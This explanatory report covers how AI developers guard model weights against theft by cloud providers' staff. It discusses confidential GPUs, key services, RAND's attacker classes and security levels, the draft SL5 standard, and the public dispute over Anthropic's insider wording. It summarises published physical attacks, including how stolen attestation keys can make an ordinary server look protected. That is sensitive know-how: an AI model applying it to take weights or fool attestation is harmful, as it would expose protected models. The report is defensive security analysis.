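Apple could work directly with Google and NVIDIA on the design and still wanted more layers of protection, which is a reason for tenants to be cautious about relying on confidential GPUs alone. The design was unfinished when Apple announced it, and the company said it would phase in the full protections over the summer. Apple has promised researchers access to live nodes in a research mode. According to InfoQ (2026), the bug bounty also covers the Google-hosted servers.

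Google runs a comparable service for its Gemini models, Private AI Compute, which it announced in November 2025 (Clarke, 2025, *Google’s Private AI Compute Mirrors Apple’s Approach to Secure Cloud AI*).

### What a confidential GPU protects

Tenants of a GPU cloud may be able to rent a confidential GPU, though they can't ask the provider to redesign its servers as Apple did. The GPU works with a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. The processor uses Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP to encrypt the virtual machine's memory and prevent the hypervisor from reading it. An operator with root on the host can still stop the virtual machine, but a copy of its memory should be useless.

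The GPU needs its own protection because it holds the weights while the model runs. In July 2023, NVIDIA's H100 became the first GPU to offer this, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. In its protected mode, the GPU blocks the host from reading its memory. Data crosses the PCIe connection encrypted, so someone who probes that connection should get nothing usable. Some information about the workload can still leak, such as the timing of memory transfers.

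A protected accelerator also has to switch off debugging features such as memory dumps and performance counters, since they could reveal the weights. Repair staff sometimes rely on these tools, so the provider would have to move the tenant's job elsewhere and restart the GPU in its normal mode before using them.

Both chips can also produce attestation reports, which show that the hardware is genuine and the protection is on. Each chip signs its reports with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.

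### One start-up, in order

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how to use these features to run a model on a provider's host without showing the provider the weights. In their design, with a confidential virtual machine and a confidential GPU, a start-up goes as follows:

1. The tenant encrypts the weights, uploads the encrypted file to cloud storage and puts the key in a key service.
2. Software on the provider's host launches the protected environment from an image. The image contains a program that can load and run a model, but no secrets, because the operator can read the image. The hardware records fingerprints of the software as it starts.
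3. The program copies the encrypted weights into the protected environment. All its traffic passes through software that the provider runs, so the operator can watch the file go by but can't read it.
4. The program creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. It obtains an attestation report that includes the public key and sends the report to the key service.
5. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the approved ones. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights with the program's public key and sends it back.
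6. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected environment, encrypts them again for the GPU and sends them across. The GPU decrypts them in its protected memory, and the model can start answering requests.

The fresh keys matter because the operator handles all the messages. The operator could record a genuine report and send it to the key service later, but could read the reply only with a private key that never left the protected environment. Before the last step, the program should also check the GPU's own report, because otherwise it might send the weights to a GPU whose protection is off.

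Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a simpler chain of trust, in which only the GPU can obtain the key. The main processor would then pass along encrypted data that it could not read.

### Where to keep the key

The provider's own key service, such as AWS's KMS, is the most convenient choice, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the provider could technically bypass the policy and decrypt the weights. A tenant who chose it while using confidential GPUs to guard against the provider's staff would still be trusting the staff who run the key service.

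The tenant can instead run a key service on its own machines, but then it has to secure the connection and get the attestation checks right. This is difficult because a mistake in checking signatures could let a malicious image through. The tenant can also run the key service inside the protected environment, so that the key never leaves it. But some protected environments have no permanent storage, so the tenant would have to keep one running at all times to avoid losing the key.

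For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a server needs to decrypt the weights. This would suit a model that runs on a few stable servers. On a large cluster, hardware fails several times a day and every replacement server needs the key, so the service would rarely be offline for long.

### Speed, chips and availability

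The measured slowdown varies with the workload. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU*, a 2024 benchmark study, found an overhead below 7 per cent for most typical requests to language models and close to zero for larger models and longer texts, compared with the 10 to 20 per cent that Jain and colleagues give. The GPU computes at nearly its normal speed, and most of the delay comes from encrypting data moving to and from the GPU. Each request sends the GPU a short text and gets a short text back. Large models spend much longer computing each answer, so the delay is a smaller share of the total time.

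Encryption should slow server startup more, because the entire set of weights has to cross the encrypted connection. Training also differs because thousands of GPUs constantly exchange data. The H100 generation does not support confidential computing for large-scale training, and Blackwell, the next generation, is only beginning to address this.

The choice of chip matters at least as much as the choice of cloud. elsiejang1 compared the main accelerators using public documents and found that only NVIDIA's offered confidential computing on the chip itself:

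| Accelerator | Confidential computing on the chip | What the tenant gets |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | Yes | Protected GPU memory and an encrypted PCIe connection |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | Yes | The same, plus encrypted traffic between GPUs |
| AMD Instinct | No | An encrypted link to a confidential virtual machine |
| Google TPU | No | A secure start-up and a built-in hardware identity |
| AWS Trainium and Inferentia | No | Nitro's isolation and its attestation |

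A Google representative confirmed the entry for TPUs at a workshop in October 2025. The gaps matter to developers that run their models on several kinds of chip, because a thief can choose whichever copy has the weakest protection. Anthropic, for example, uses TPUs, Trainium and NVIDIA GPUs.

Google Cloud offers NVIDIA GPUs with the protected mode, and AWS customers who rent NVIDIA GPUs can combine it with Nitro, according to elsiejang1. Microsoft has sold Azure virtual machines with confidential H100s since 2024.

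It is less clear which GPU clouds offer confidential GPU computing. Their NVIDIA servers may have suitable chips, but many rent out bare metal with no hypervisor to create a confidential virtual machine. A tenant could set one up itself if the processor's protection is switched on in the server's firmware, but the provider controls that setting through the management controller. Tenants should therefore ask for a server that passes attestation, rather than one that has the right GPU.

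NVIDIA also promotes the feature for servers outside the cloud. Its *Confidential AI Solutions* describes how Dell and SpaceXAI use Blackwell GPUs to protect AI models on customers' own premises, where the customer's staff run the host and the model's owner wants to keep the weights from them.

### Trust in the chip makers

A tenant who no longer trusts the operator still has to trust the companies that make the chips. If someone stole a manufacturer's signing key, or a government forced the manufacturer to use it, an ordinary server could pass as a protected one. The key service would then release the key that decrypts the weights. Tenants can't detect this from the attestation report, because the signature would be valid. Apple's requirement for two independent vendors reduces the risk, but few tenants could build such a system themselves.

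NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs also rely on the protected environment in the main processor to isolate memory and check code. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting the most sensitive models, criticises this design because the GPU should control both functions itself. With this design, if an attacker breaks Intel's or AMD's protection, NVIDIA's may fail too.

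The draft points to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, as a promising alternative. With this design, the tenant does not have to trust the main processor, because the accelerator itself controls who can read its memory. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such features take years to develop, and that AI developers can influence them only while a chip is still being designed. Tenants who rent GPUs today have to trust the main processor.

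### Leaks through the tenant's own software

A bug in approved software can still leak the weights. The program that holds them also has to read requests from users and replies from other services, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a bug in how it reads this input could let an attacker run code inside the protected environment. An operator is well placed to try this because the program's traffic passes through the host. Running as little software as possible inside the environment gives an attacker fewer bugs to exploit.

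Old versions with known holes are a risk here, as they are for Google's services, if the key service still accepts their fingerprints. The tenant has to remove an image's fingerprint from the key policy as soon as it retires the image. It also has to refuse keys to environments in debug mode, because that mode lets the host look inside them.

Attestation also can't reveal malicious code that the tenant's own staff put into an image before it was approved. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds, in which two parties separately compile the same source code and compare the results. This would expose code added during the build but not malicious code already in the source, so someone still has to review the source.

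### Attacks with physical access

Operators also have physical access to the machines, and in the autumn of 2025 researchers published three attacks that used such access to defeat protected memory. One, Battering RAM, by a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, broke the protections of AMD's SEV-SNP and of SGX, an older Intel technology, with about $50 of equipment. Another, WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted the key that an SGX server uses to sign its attestation reports.

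Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail, by much the same American team, carried out a similar attack on servers with the newer DDR5, using equipment that cost under $1,000. It extracted secret keys from machines using Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the technologies that confidential GPUs depend on. It also showed that stolen attestation keys could undermine NVIDIA's protection, allowing an AI workload to run unprotected while appearing to be protected.

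The results support the draft's criticism of Blackwell, since the researchers didn't need to break the GPU. They also make attestation keys as valuable as the weights, because an attacker with such a key could make an ordinary server look protected and request the key that decrypts the weights from the tenant's key service. Unless the key service also checked which individual machine the request came from, the attacker could even use an attestation key taken from a server they had bought.

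Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, so tenants can't count on chip makers to fix these vulnerabilities. The exclusion is reasonable if the main worry is a remote hacker, but it is a poor fit for a rented GPU cluster, where technicians open servers every week to replace parts and $1,000 of equipment is a trivial expense for anyone who wants a frontier model. The skill required is a bigger obstacle, but an intelligence service could supply it and bribe a technician.

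Apple's defences against physical attacks are mostly procedural. It photographs the components of its servers at high resolution during manufacture, seals each server and activates a tamper switch. Several teams check each server again when it reaches the data centre, while an outside observer monitors the process. On Google's cloud, the ledger of machines should stop someone from using keys stolen from an unlisted server.

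A GPU cloud tenant could make a simple version of the ledger by getting a list of its machines from the provider and having its key service release keys only to those machines. The provider's technicians could still reach the listed machines, so the tenant would also need the provider to send two people to every repair and to wipe the server before anyone opens it.

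## Proposed security levels and what they require of host access

The number of these precautions a tenant needs depends on who might try to steal the weights. A login rule that stops a resentful engineer may not stop an intelligence service that has worked on the problem for a year. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attackers into five classes and lists the defences that would probably stop each one. Readers can use those lists to judge how different clouds handle staff access.

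### Five classes of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI developers, government security specialists and two specialists in insider threats. RAND describes each operational capacity (OC) class by the people, time and money behind one operation, and names a security level (SL) that should stop attackers in that class.

| Class | Roughly what the attacker has | Level meant to stop it |
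|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some skill, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million and a state's help | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion and a state's full resources | SL5 |

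RAND groups insiders with crime syndicates because the two cost about the same to defend against, although only some of the defences overlap. SL3 is therefore the first level meant to stop an insider. RAND excludes insiders from the threat model for SL2, though it says they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

The experts also estimated how likely one operation of each class would be to succeed with each method of attack against an average technology company with SL1 security. They gave the most capable OC3 attackers a 60 to 80 per cent chance with bribery, and OC1 and OC2 attackers at most 20 per cent. They rated getting a trained candidate hired into a sensitive job as harder, with at most a 20 per cent chance for OC3 attackers but more than 80 per cent for OC5 attackers. These figures are rough averages of opinion, and success means only that the attacker gets closer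 to the weights.

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND calls the lists benchmarks, not a standard, and expects security teams to adapt them.

### SL3 ends direct access to the weights

At SL1, a developer can keep its weights with a standard cloud provider. The developer limits access to relevant groups of employees and logs which account opened the weights. Each person has their own account and may not share it.

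SL2 requires the developer to store the weights only on servers and to keep their decryption keys in a key management system. Staff need a hardware security key to access the weights, and the logs go to a system where nobody can edit them. But the whole development team can still have access, and any member acting alone could copy the weights.

At SL3, even authorized users lose direct read access to the weights, because anyone who can read them can easily copy them. RAND offers three alternatives. The first is a reviewed service that performs only a narrow task, such as taking in text and returning the model's answer. RAND warns that such a service can still leak the weights. Even a function that returns a single weight by its number would let a thief collect them all through repeated calls.

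The second alternative lets researchers run any code they like on a server that strictly limits outgoing data. RAND suggests a total of less than 1 per cent of the weights' size per year, and gives as an example a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte for each of 50 researchers. These figures conflict for a one-terabyte model, because one researcher using the full quota would take 1.2 per cent in a year. The quota would still strongly protect against a lone thief. RAND assumes that a thief can store each weight in 4 bits and keep a usable model, so a trillion-parameter model shrinks to 500 gigabytes. One researcher would need about 42 years to take that much, while all 50 together would need 10 months.

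The third alternative is a room with an isolated network. Engineers can work freely with the weights there, but no storage device may enter or leave.

RAND also caps access at 100 people for the server with limited output, 50 for the isolated room and 20 for copying the weights. The experts disagreed about these caps more than about most measures. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible.

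SL3 introduces multi-party authorization for a limited set of actions. At least two people must approve any update to sensitive code. Making an authorized copy of the full weights requires several approvals, including one from a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. Security staff review other sensitive actions before they happen, and permissions expire unless someone renews them.

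A second approver therefore isn't enough to make a root shell acceptable at RAND's SL3, because an engineer whose session has been approved can still read the weights from memory and send them out. The provider would also have to limit the host's output, isolate the host, or remove the weights before anyone logs in.

RAND also requires that nobody be able to bypass the code approval rule, for example with a command that forces a change through. Google's emergency flag for running unreviewed code looks like such a bypass on services where one engineer can use it alone.

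RAND wrote these measures for AI developers, but they also affect cloud providers' staff. At SL3, no third-party service may have access to the weights, and any supplier whose employees could reach sensitive material must match the developer's own security. If a GPU cloud had 14 on-call staff with root access, and the developer counted them toward RAND's limit of 20 people able to copy the weights, only six places would remain.

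SL3 also requires a programme against insider threats, with background checks for everyone and extensive screening every six months for staff with access to weights or sensitive systems. RAND wants staff to know how to report a concern, and cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40 per cent of those cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

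### What SL4 and SL5 add

SL4 is meant to withstand state attackers, so RAND no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. The weights stay in a protected setup, which can be a single server or a whole data centre, and hardware such as low-bandwidth cables limits how much data can leave it. RAND suggests capping this at 5 per cent of the weights' size per year but says the right figure needs more research.

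For a one-terabyte model, that limit allows about 13 kilobits per second. A token, the unit of text a model produces, takes roughly four bytes, so the whole setup could send out about 400 tokens per second. This might be enough for a research team, but a public service would need many setups. If each had its own limit, a thief who controlled 20 of them could take a full copy in a year.

SL4 is also where RAND asks for confidential computing. In 2024, it thought the technology might not be ready for production on GPUs, but included it because the experts overwhelmingly agreed on its importance. RAND sets three conditions:

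- The protected environment generates the key to the weights and is the only place that stores it.
- Only audited, signed code runs there, and it sends out only the model's answers.
- The hardware withstands physical attack.

Cloud providers now sell confidential GPUs, but the physical attacks of 2025 suggest that the hardware condition cannot yet be met. The start-up process that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe does not meet the first condition either, because a separate key service holds the key. Their option of running that service inside the protected environment comes closer.

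People near the machines face tighter rules too. No individual or pair may reach the protected setup without further approval. Changes to code that handles the weights must wait, for example at least 24 hours, so that several people can see them. The delay is meant to stop an attacker who takes over two employees' computers and uses one to approve the other's change overnight.

RAND suspects that a standard cloud service can't provide such a setup, although a "more boutique service" might. The tenant's hardware would need at least its own room. RAND also says that third parties must never have access to the weights or the protected setup. Taken literally, this rules out the cloud provider's technicians, so the developer's own staff would have to repair the machines.

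At SL5, nobody may interact with the system alone. Copies of the weights stay either on a network with no outside connections or inside a specialised device that runs the model but cannot output its weights. As far as RAND knew, no such device existed in 2024. SL5 also prohibits backup methods for recovering lost keys, which would rule out emergency keys like the ones Google stores offline for lockouts.

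RAND forbids breaking a security rule even when the system is down, for example by connecting an outside device to fix a critical fault. A provider that guarantees 99 per cent uptime would struggle to accept this rule. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 wasn't yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

The experts broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The lists for SL4 and SL5 are therefore a compromise between these views.

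These output limits work only because weights are large. In July, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) set out a parallel RAND scale for the methods and know-how behind AI systems. A thief can learn some of these from a short conversation or a glance at a screen, so the scale relies mainly on dividing knowledge between people. The documents that Linwei Ding took from Google were closer to this kind of secret than to weights.

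### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026. The group thanks contributors including the security chiefs of OpenAI and the GPU cloud Fluidstack, but being named does not imply endorsement. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as additions to NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls, and kept the catalogue's labels. They concentrated on measures that take years to prepare and expect to revise the draft significantly.

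The draft describes a network with no outside connections. Isolated areas of the network, called Weight Enclaves, hold the protected models, and only software inside an enclave can work directly with the weights. Three controls affect administrators most directly.

AC-3(2), on dual authorization, requires two people to approve the most sensitive commands. The developer chooses these commands, with emphasis on those that affect the weights or their keys, and as with Google's proxies, the protection depends on that choice. At least one of the two people must be a custodian, someone in the most trusted group of staff. Software can enforce the rule, or the developer can split a key so that neither person holds all of it. The catalogue suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder.

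CM-7(5) allows only software on an approved list to run inside a Weight Enclave. Each program must first pass testing and carry a cryptographic signature. The control also bans interactive coding environments, so nobody can explore the weights from a command line or a notebook. A researcher must instead write a program and submit it for testing before running it. In RAND's isolated room, the same researcher could run anything. The draft thus restricts the developer's own researchers in the way AWS and Apple restrict their operators. AI-written experiments can run without full human review, but only in confined environments outside the enclaves.

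PE-2(3) governs entry to Red Zones, the hardened areas that contain all the hardware. Two authorized people must be present at all times, and a custodian must escort anyone who isn't one, including the hardware manufacturer's engineers. Escorting repairs would take a lot of custodians' time, since a cluster of 1,000 servers could need dozens of repairs a month at IBM's failure rate. The control requires a log of what visitors do but sets no requirement for the escort's technical skill. A custodian might therefore not understand a repair well enough to be an effective escort, which was also a problem with some of Microsoft's digital escorts.

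The draft also tries to make root on the host useless for theft. Another control, SC-49, requires the accelerator to restrict which parts of its memory the host can read, in a way that even a privileged user on the host cannot override. Current chips such as NVIDIA's Blackwell don't meet this requirement. Thiergart and colleagues add that signed code is not enough if someone can combine approved operations in a harmful order. They suggest making the accelerator's firmware check the sequence, or joining operations into larger programs that the developer has tested as a whole. A hardware limit on outgoing data still slows theft if all these measures fail.

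### Can a company vet its own staff?

Thiergart and colleagues grade every job by sensitivity, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. At SenL-4 and SenL-5, the company also interviews the employee and their referees. Obligations increase with sensitivity, from a standard confidentiality agreement to reporting foreign contacts, giving notice of travel and accepting restrictions after leaving.

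The company repeats the checks every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. RAND's SL3 list includes extensive screening every six months for people with access to weights, so the SenL-5 draft is less demanding on this point even though it is for a higher level. The draft's continuous monitoring of custodians may make up some of the difference.

When a private company vets its staff, it can use only sources lawfully open to it. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether such vetting can be enough for SL5. They suggest that developers may need classified government contracts, information-sharing arrangements, or new laws. They are also unsure how to screen foreign employees to an equivalent standard, and whether privacy laws in states such as California would allow the monitoring.

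Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, called the US government's clearance process too slow for the AI industry. She also said that a very high proportion of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens, and that some of them may hold critical jobs that nobody else could fill. Limiting access to cleared citizens could therefore exclude some of the engineers who know the systems best.

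Thiergart and colleagues use dual authorization to partly make up for the weakness of private vetting, since a spy who passes the checks still can't act alone. This is sensible, but RAND's experts thought a top state operation could probably get a candidate hired at an ordinary technology company. A state that can place one employee may be able to place or coerce a second.

### Where each access arrangement could fit

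Neither RAND nor the Task Force has graded cloud providers' staff access. The placements below are inferred by comparing RAND's measures with what the providers or their testers have described. Each is an upper limit that assumes the rest of the system is good enough for that level.

| Arrangement | Highest level, inferred | What holds it there |
|---|---|---|
| Several operators share one root key | Below SL1 | SL1 bans shared accounts |
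| Each operator logs in alone under their own name, with protected logs | SL2 | The operator can read the weights directly |
| The tenant runs the operating system, but an operator can log in to the BMC alone | SL2 | The BMC can provide a way into the host |
| Software or a colleague approves a temporary root session | SL2 | Approval does not limit what the session can copy |
| Narrow commands, reviewed code and no routine shell | SL3 | The host is not isolated and has no hardware limit on output |
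| No login at all, with reviewed code | SL3 | The same limits, and the provider's technicians can reach the machines |
| No login, a confidential GPU and keys the tenant controls | SL3, with parts of SL4 | Current hardware does not withstand physical attack |

Azure's temporary access belongs in the fourth row when it gives an engineer root. That access meets SL3's ban on permanent permissions but not its ban on direct reading. The key on the cluster that SemiAnalysis tested belongs in the first row only if several employees use it, which the audit did not establish.

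Google is hard to place because its narrow commands fit SL3, but its offline emergency keys open an unrestricted shell. A strict reader would put any host that those keys can open at SL2. This emergency access matters less if fetching a key takes two people and the host holds no weights at the time.

AWS's Nitro has a stronger claim to SL3 on staff access, because it has no emergency shell and requires two reviewers for changes to its software. But RAND's SL3 list also requires a cloud network dedicated to sensitive data, and names standard AWS as one that doesn't qualify. It also bars the tenant from sharing a machine with other organisations. A small virtual machine on standard AWS would fail both requirements, even though no operator can log in to its host. Renting a whole server in AWS GovCloud, which RAND accepts as a dedicated network, would meet both.

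SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight. Removing staff logins gives a tenant one layer. A confidential GPU could supply a second if the same people can't switch off both, so a tenant aiming for SL3 has a reason to use a confidential GPU before RAND's list requires it.

Host access is one of dozens of requirements, and RAND warns that strength against one kind of attack doesn't compensate for weakness against another. A tenant could rent servers that the cloud provider's staff can't log in to and still fall below SL3 because one of the tenant's own administrators, acting alone, can decrypt the weights. The levels also cover software updates, outside testing, office security and the suppliers of every component.

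### Where AI developers stand

No public audit places AI developers on this scale. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few advanced ones might have started some SL4 work, and that others were much further behind. She said this was her own estimate and that nobody had stated it publicly. She co-leads the Task Force, which gives her contact with the companies but also an interest in showing that they need to do more. The estimate is more than a year old.

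Thiergart said in the same talk that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, although she expected this to become less common. SL2 forbids this, so a developer with a copy on a laptop has not reached that level, however well its cloud provider controls the hosts.

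## What AI developers promise about their compute providers' staff

A developer's promise to protect its model weights is worth much less if it leaves out the staff of the companies whose servers the developer rents. This mostly concerns developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because Google DeepMind belongs to the company that runs its data centres. Anthropic's promise is especially useful to examine because two Anthropic employees and an outside critic have argued in public about whether it covers cloud providers' staff.

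### The wording before 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, took effect on 14 May 2025. It defines AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that Anthropic applies as its models become more dangerous. A model needs ASL-3 if, for example, it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. At that level, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal the weights, and listed the attackers it had in mind:

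| Attacker | Covered by ASL-3 security |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime and terrorist groups | Yes |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | Yes |
| State programmes that specifically target Anthropic | No |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and new attack methods | No |
| Insiders who cannot get access to systems that process weights | Yes |
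| Insiders who have that access or can request it for a limited time | No |
| Cloud providers' staff | Not mentioned |

Anthropic excluded "sophisticated" insiders from its promise, using the word to refer to their access, not their skill. The promise therefore covered the insiders who would find theft hardest. If cloud staff count as insiders, it left out both a GPU cloud engineer with a root key and an Azure engineer eligible to request temporary access to a host.

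The previous version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic widened the exclusion eight days before it first activated ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4. It argued that the weapons risk comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a trick that gets around a model's safeguards) is more likely to cause this than theft. It added that the "relatively small number of employees" able to steal a model does not change the risk much. This is reasonable if a thief keeps the weights private, but a single thief who published them would give everyone an unguarded model.

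Anthropic's policy required the company to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment. It also required an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to review major contracts for consistency with the policy. But neither rule settles whether a partner's employees count as insiders.

Anthropic's more detailed plans concern its own staff. Its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) has a non-binding list from October 2024 that includes temporary access to weights, a hardware security key, a written justification and a colleague's approval. An operator with root on a rented host would bypass all of these controls. The list also includes planting fake model weights to catch intruders, which might expose a thief searching through storage but not one copying a running model.

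### Habryka's argument

In November 2025, Anthropic announced a deal to offer Claude from Microsoft's data centres. The same day, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published a post there arguing that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. He had sent Anthropic roughly the same argument a month or two earlier. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, reasons as follows:

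1. Anthropic promised to withstand corporate espionage teams and made no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Those companies' employees are not "insiders", which means people who work at Anthropic. They don't fit the exception for about ten highly resourced groups either, because they would not need state backing or new attack methods.
2. The weights are in many ordinary data centres, since customers can use Claude in many of the three companies' cloud regions.
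3. A senior executive at one of these companies could give an espionage team almost unlimited physical access. The team could alter access logs, for example, or redirect a new copy of the model to a machine it controlled. Anthropic probably has no cameras or tamper-proof logs of its own to detect this.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty, because most of the defences that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend are not standard in data centres.

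Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably in violation, though he did not think its choice was especially reckless. In a postscript, he added that he suspected the Microsoft deal had exposed the weights to weaker attackers, because he understood Microsoft's data centres to be less secure than Amazon's or Google's. He said he was "really not confident" about this.

There may be fewer data centres than regions, because a cloud can forward requests from one region to another. But the argument holds if a provider could take the weights from even one data centre.

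In the third step, the provider itself steals the weights. Nitro's lack of an administrator login and Google's requirement that a second person approve access are weak protections if the provider's leadership orders the theft.

The difficulty of the theft is less certain. The attacks published in autumn 2025 defeated protected memory with cheap equipment, though they took considerable skill. Amazon and Google also design some of the chips that run Claude, and those chips have no built-in confidential computing. A provider that designs a chip and signs its firmware is much better placed to read the chip's memory than an outsider with a probe. "Without too much difficulty" is therefore plausible for a company-wide operation but would be wrong for an ordinary AWS technician.

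### What Anthropic replied

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered first. He said that Anthropic extends ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including the clouds, and had made no exceptions, but that he could not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the providers could extract the weights even with an executive's support. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern.

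Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, also said that the exclusion put this threat out of scope. The two replies are compatible, because Anthropic can apply ASL-3 everywhere without exception if ASL-3 leaves out the people in question. Together, though, they are less reassuring than Clinton's first answer alone.

Karnofsky gave two reasons for counting cloud staff as insiders. A definition published by CISA seemed to support this broader meaning of the term. He also thought it natural to group together everyone with authorized access, because they are hard to defend against for similar reasons and the company has its own incentive to keep the group small and vetted.

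Security specialists do often use the word that broadly, but the policy's text supports Habryka's reading. Anthropic attached its definition of insider risk to the words "internal employees", and justified the exclusion by saying that few "employees" could steal a model. Its ASL-2 requirements cover vendors under "supply chain" and the insider risk programme under "workforce". Habryka added that, on Anthropic's reading, the company could send unencrypted weights to a rival's chief executive in return for a promise not to use them, without breaching its policy.

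Habryka estimated that the broad reading excludes 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others he had asked expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorized access to the weights, and thought the excluded group would include more Anthropic staff than partner staff.

This exposed another problem with the definition, which refers to access to "systems that process model weights". Any technician who can open the server has that access. Karnofsky had understood the definition to mean authorized access to the weights themselves, and said he wasn't sure why the policy was worded differently. Habryka replied that on this narrower meaning, most data centre executives are not sophisticated insiders, so the policy covers theft by them after all.

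It was still unclear whether people who can reach the machines, but have no permission to read the weights, could copy them. Karnofsky guessed that this would be quite difficult but said he was not personally confident. The difficulty depends heavily on the provider. An engineer with a shared root key at a GPU cloud could probably do it in minutes, while AWS's design gives its engineers no login.

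### How likely is theft by a provider?

Karnofsky also doubted that cloud companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such theft before AI becomes far more capable. He worried mainly about individuals and small groups of terrorists, and saw little added risk from a large company holding a copy of the weights.

Habryka considered such a theft unlikely but possible. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team at about 50 per cent, and the chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year at about 6 per cent. He compared the scandal that would follow to the one over Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, a risk that a large company did take.

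These are one person's guesses. Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, so stealing its weights would damage their own investment, though Google develops competing models and has more to learn from the weights. Karnofsky seems right that this is a small part of the present danger, but that does not support his reading of the text, because Anthropic chose to list corporate espionage teams.

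Anthropic partly decides for itself whether it formally broke its policy, because it resolves unintentional ambiguities by following the judgment of its chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer. It aims to clarify such ambiguities in the next update. Habryka suggested explicitly exempting the major compute providers, replacing the word "insider", or at least defining it. Karnofsky said he would argue for a clarification or revision.

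### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic rewrote its entire Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains that the old policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to do alone.

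In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections, but the policy no longer lists the attackers those protections should stop, and it does not define an insider. Anthropic has therefore removed the disputed sentence that Habryka's charge of a breach relied on, without settling what that sentence meant. The change does not affect the providers' ability to take the weights.

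One part of the new policy might cover a rogue operator better than the old policy did. For models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that weight theft will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it. To make that argument convincingly, a developer would have to consider a cloud engineer who sells the weights to such a group, whether or not the engineer counts as an insider.

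For models that could automate AI research, the policy recommends stricter security, roughly in line with RAND's SL4, and protection even against "malicious employees and other insiders" with the most access. It also mentions contractors, but in a passage about people getting around a developer's internal rules for using its models. It does not name cloud providers' staff. RAND's own SL4 would keep them away from the weights entirely, and it is unclear whether "roughly in line" includes that requirement.

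The recommendations also make an exception that bears on Habryka's case. Companies that belong to a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. If Google and Microsoft joined one, a developer following these recommendations could rent servers from them without defending against theft by the companies themselves. This would make sense if the regime could detect such theft, but a provider's copy of another company's weights would be hard to find.

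Anthropic's policy now requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its safeguards and how well they work. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February and has an appendix on the security of model weights. Anthropic may redact the public versions to meet contractual obligations to other companies, and these redactions could cover its arrangements with cloud providers. Outside reviewers get a fuller text, but the policy requires a review only when a report on models that could automate AI research has significant redactions, or when the trust that helps oversee Anthropic asks for one.

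### What a contract can add

Clinton's refusal to discuss partnerships is normal because large computing deals are usually confidential. Outsiders can read AWS's standard service terms or SF Compute's requirements for suppliers, but not the terms a leading developer negotiated. SemiAnalysis reports that leading developers generally allow operators at most read-only access. If a provider changes that limit, the consequences depend on whether the developer wrote it into the contract or only set up the servers that way.

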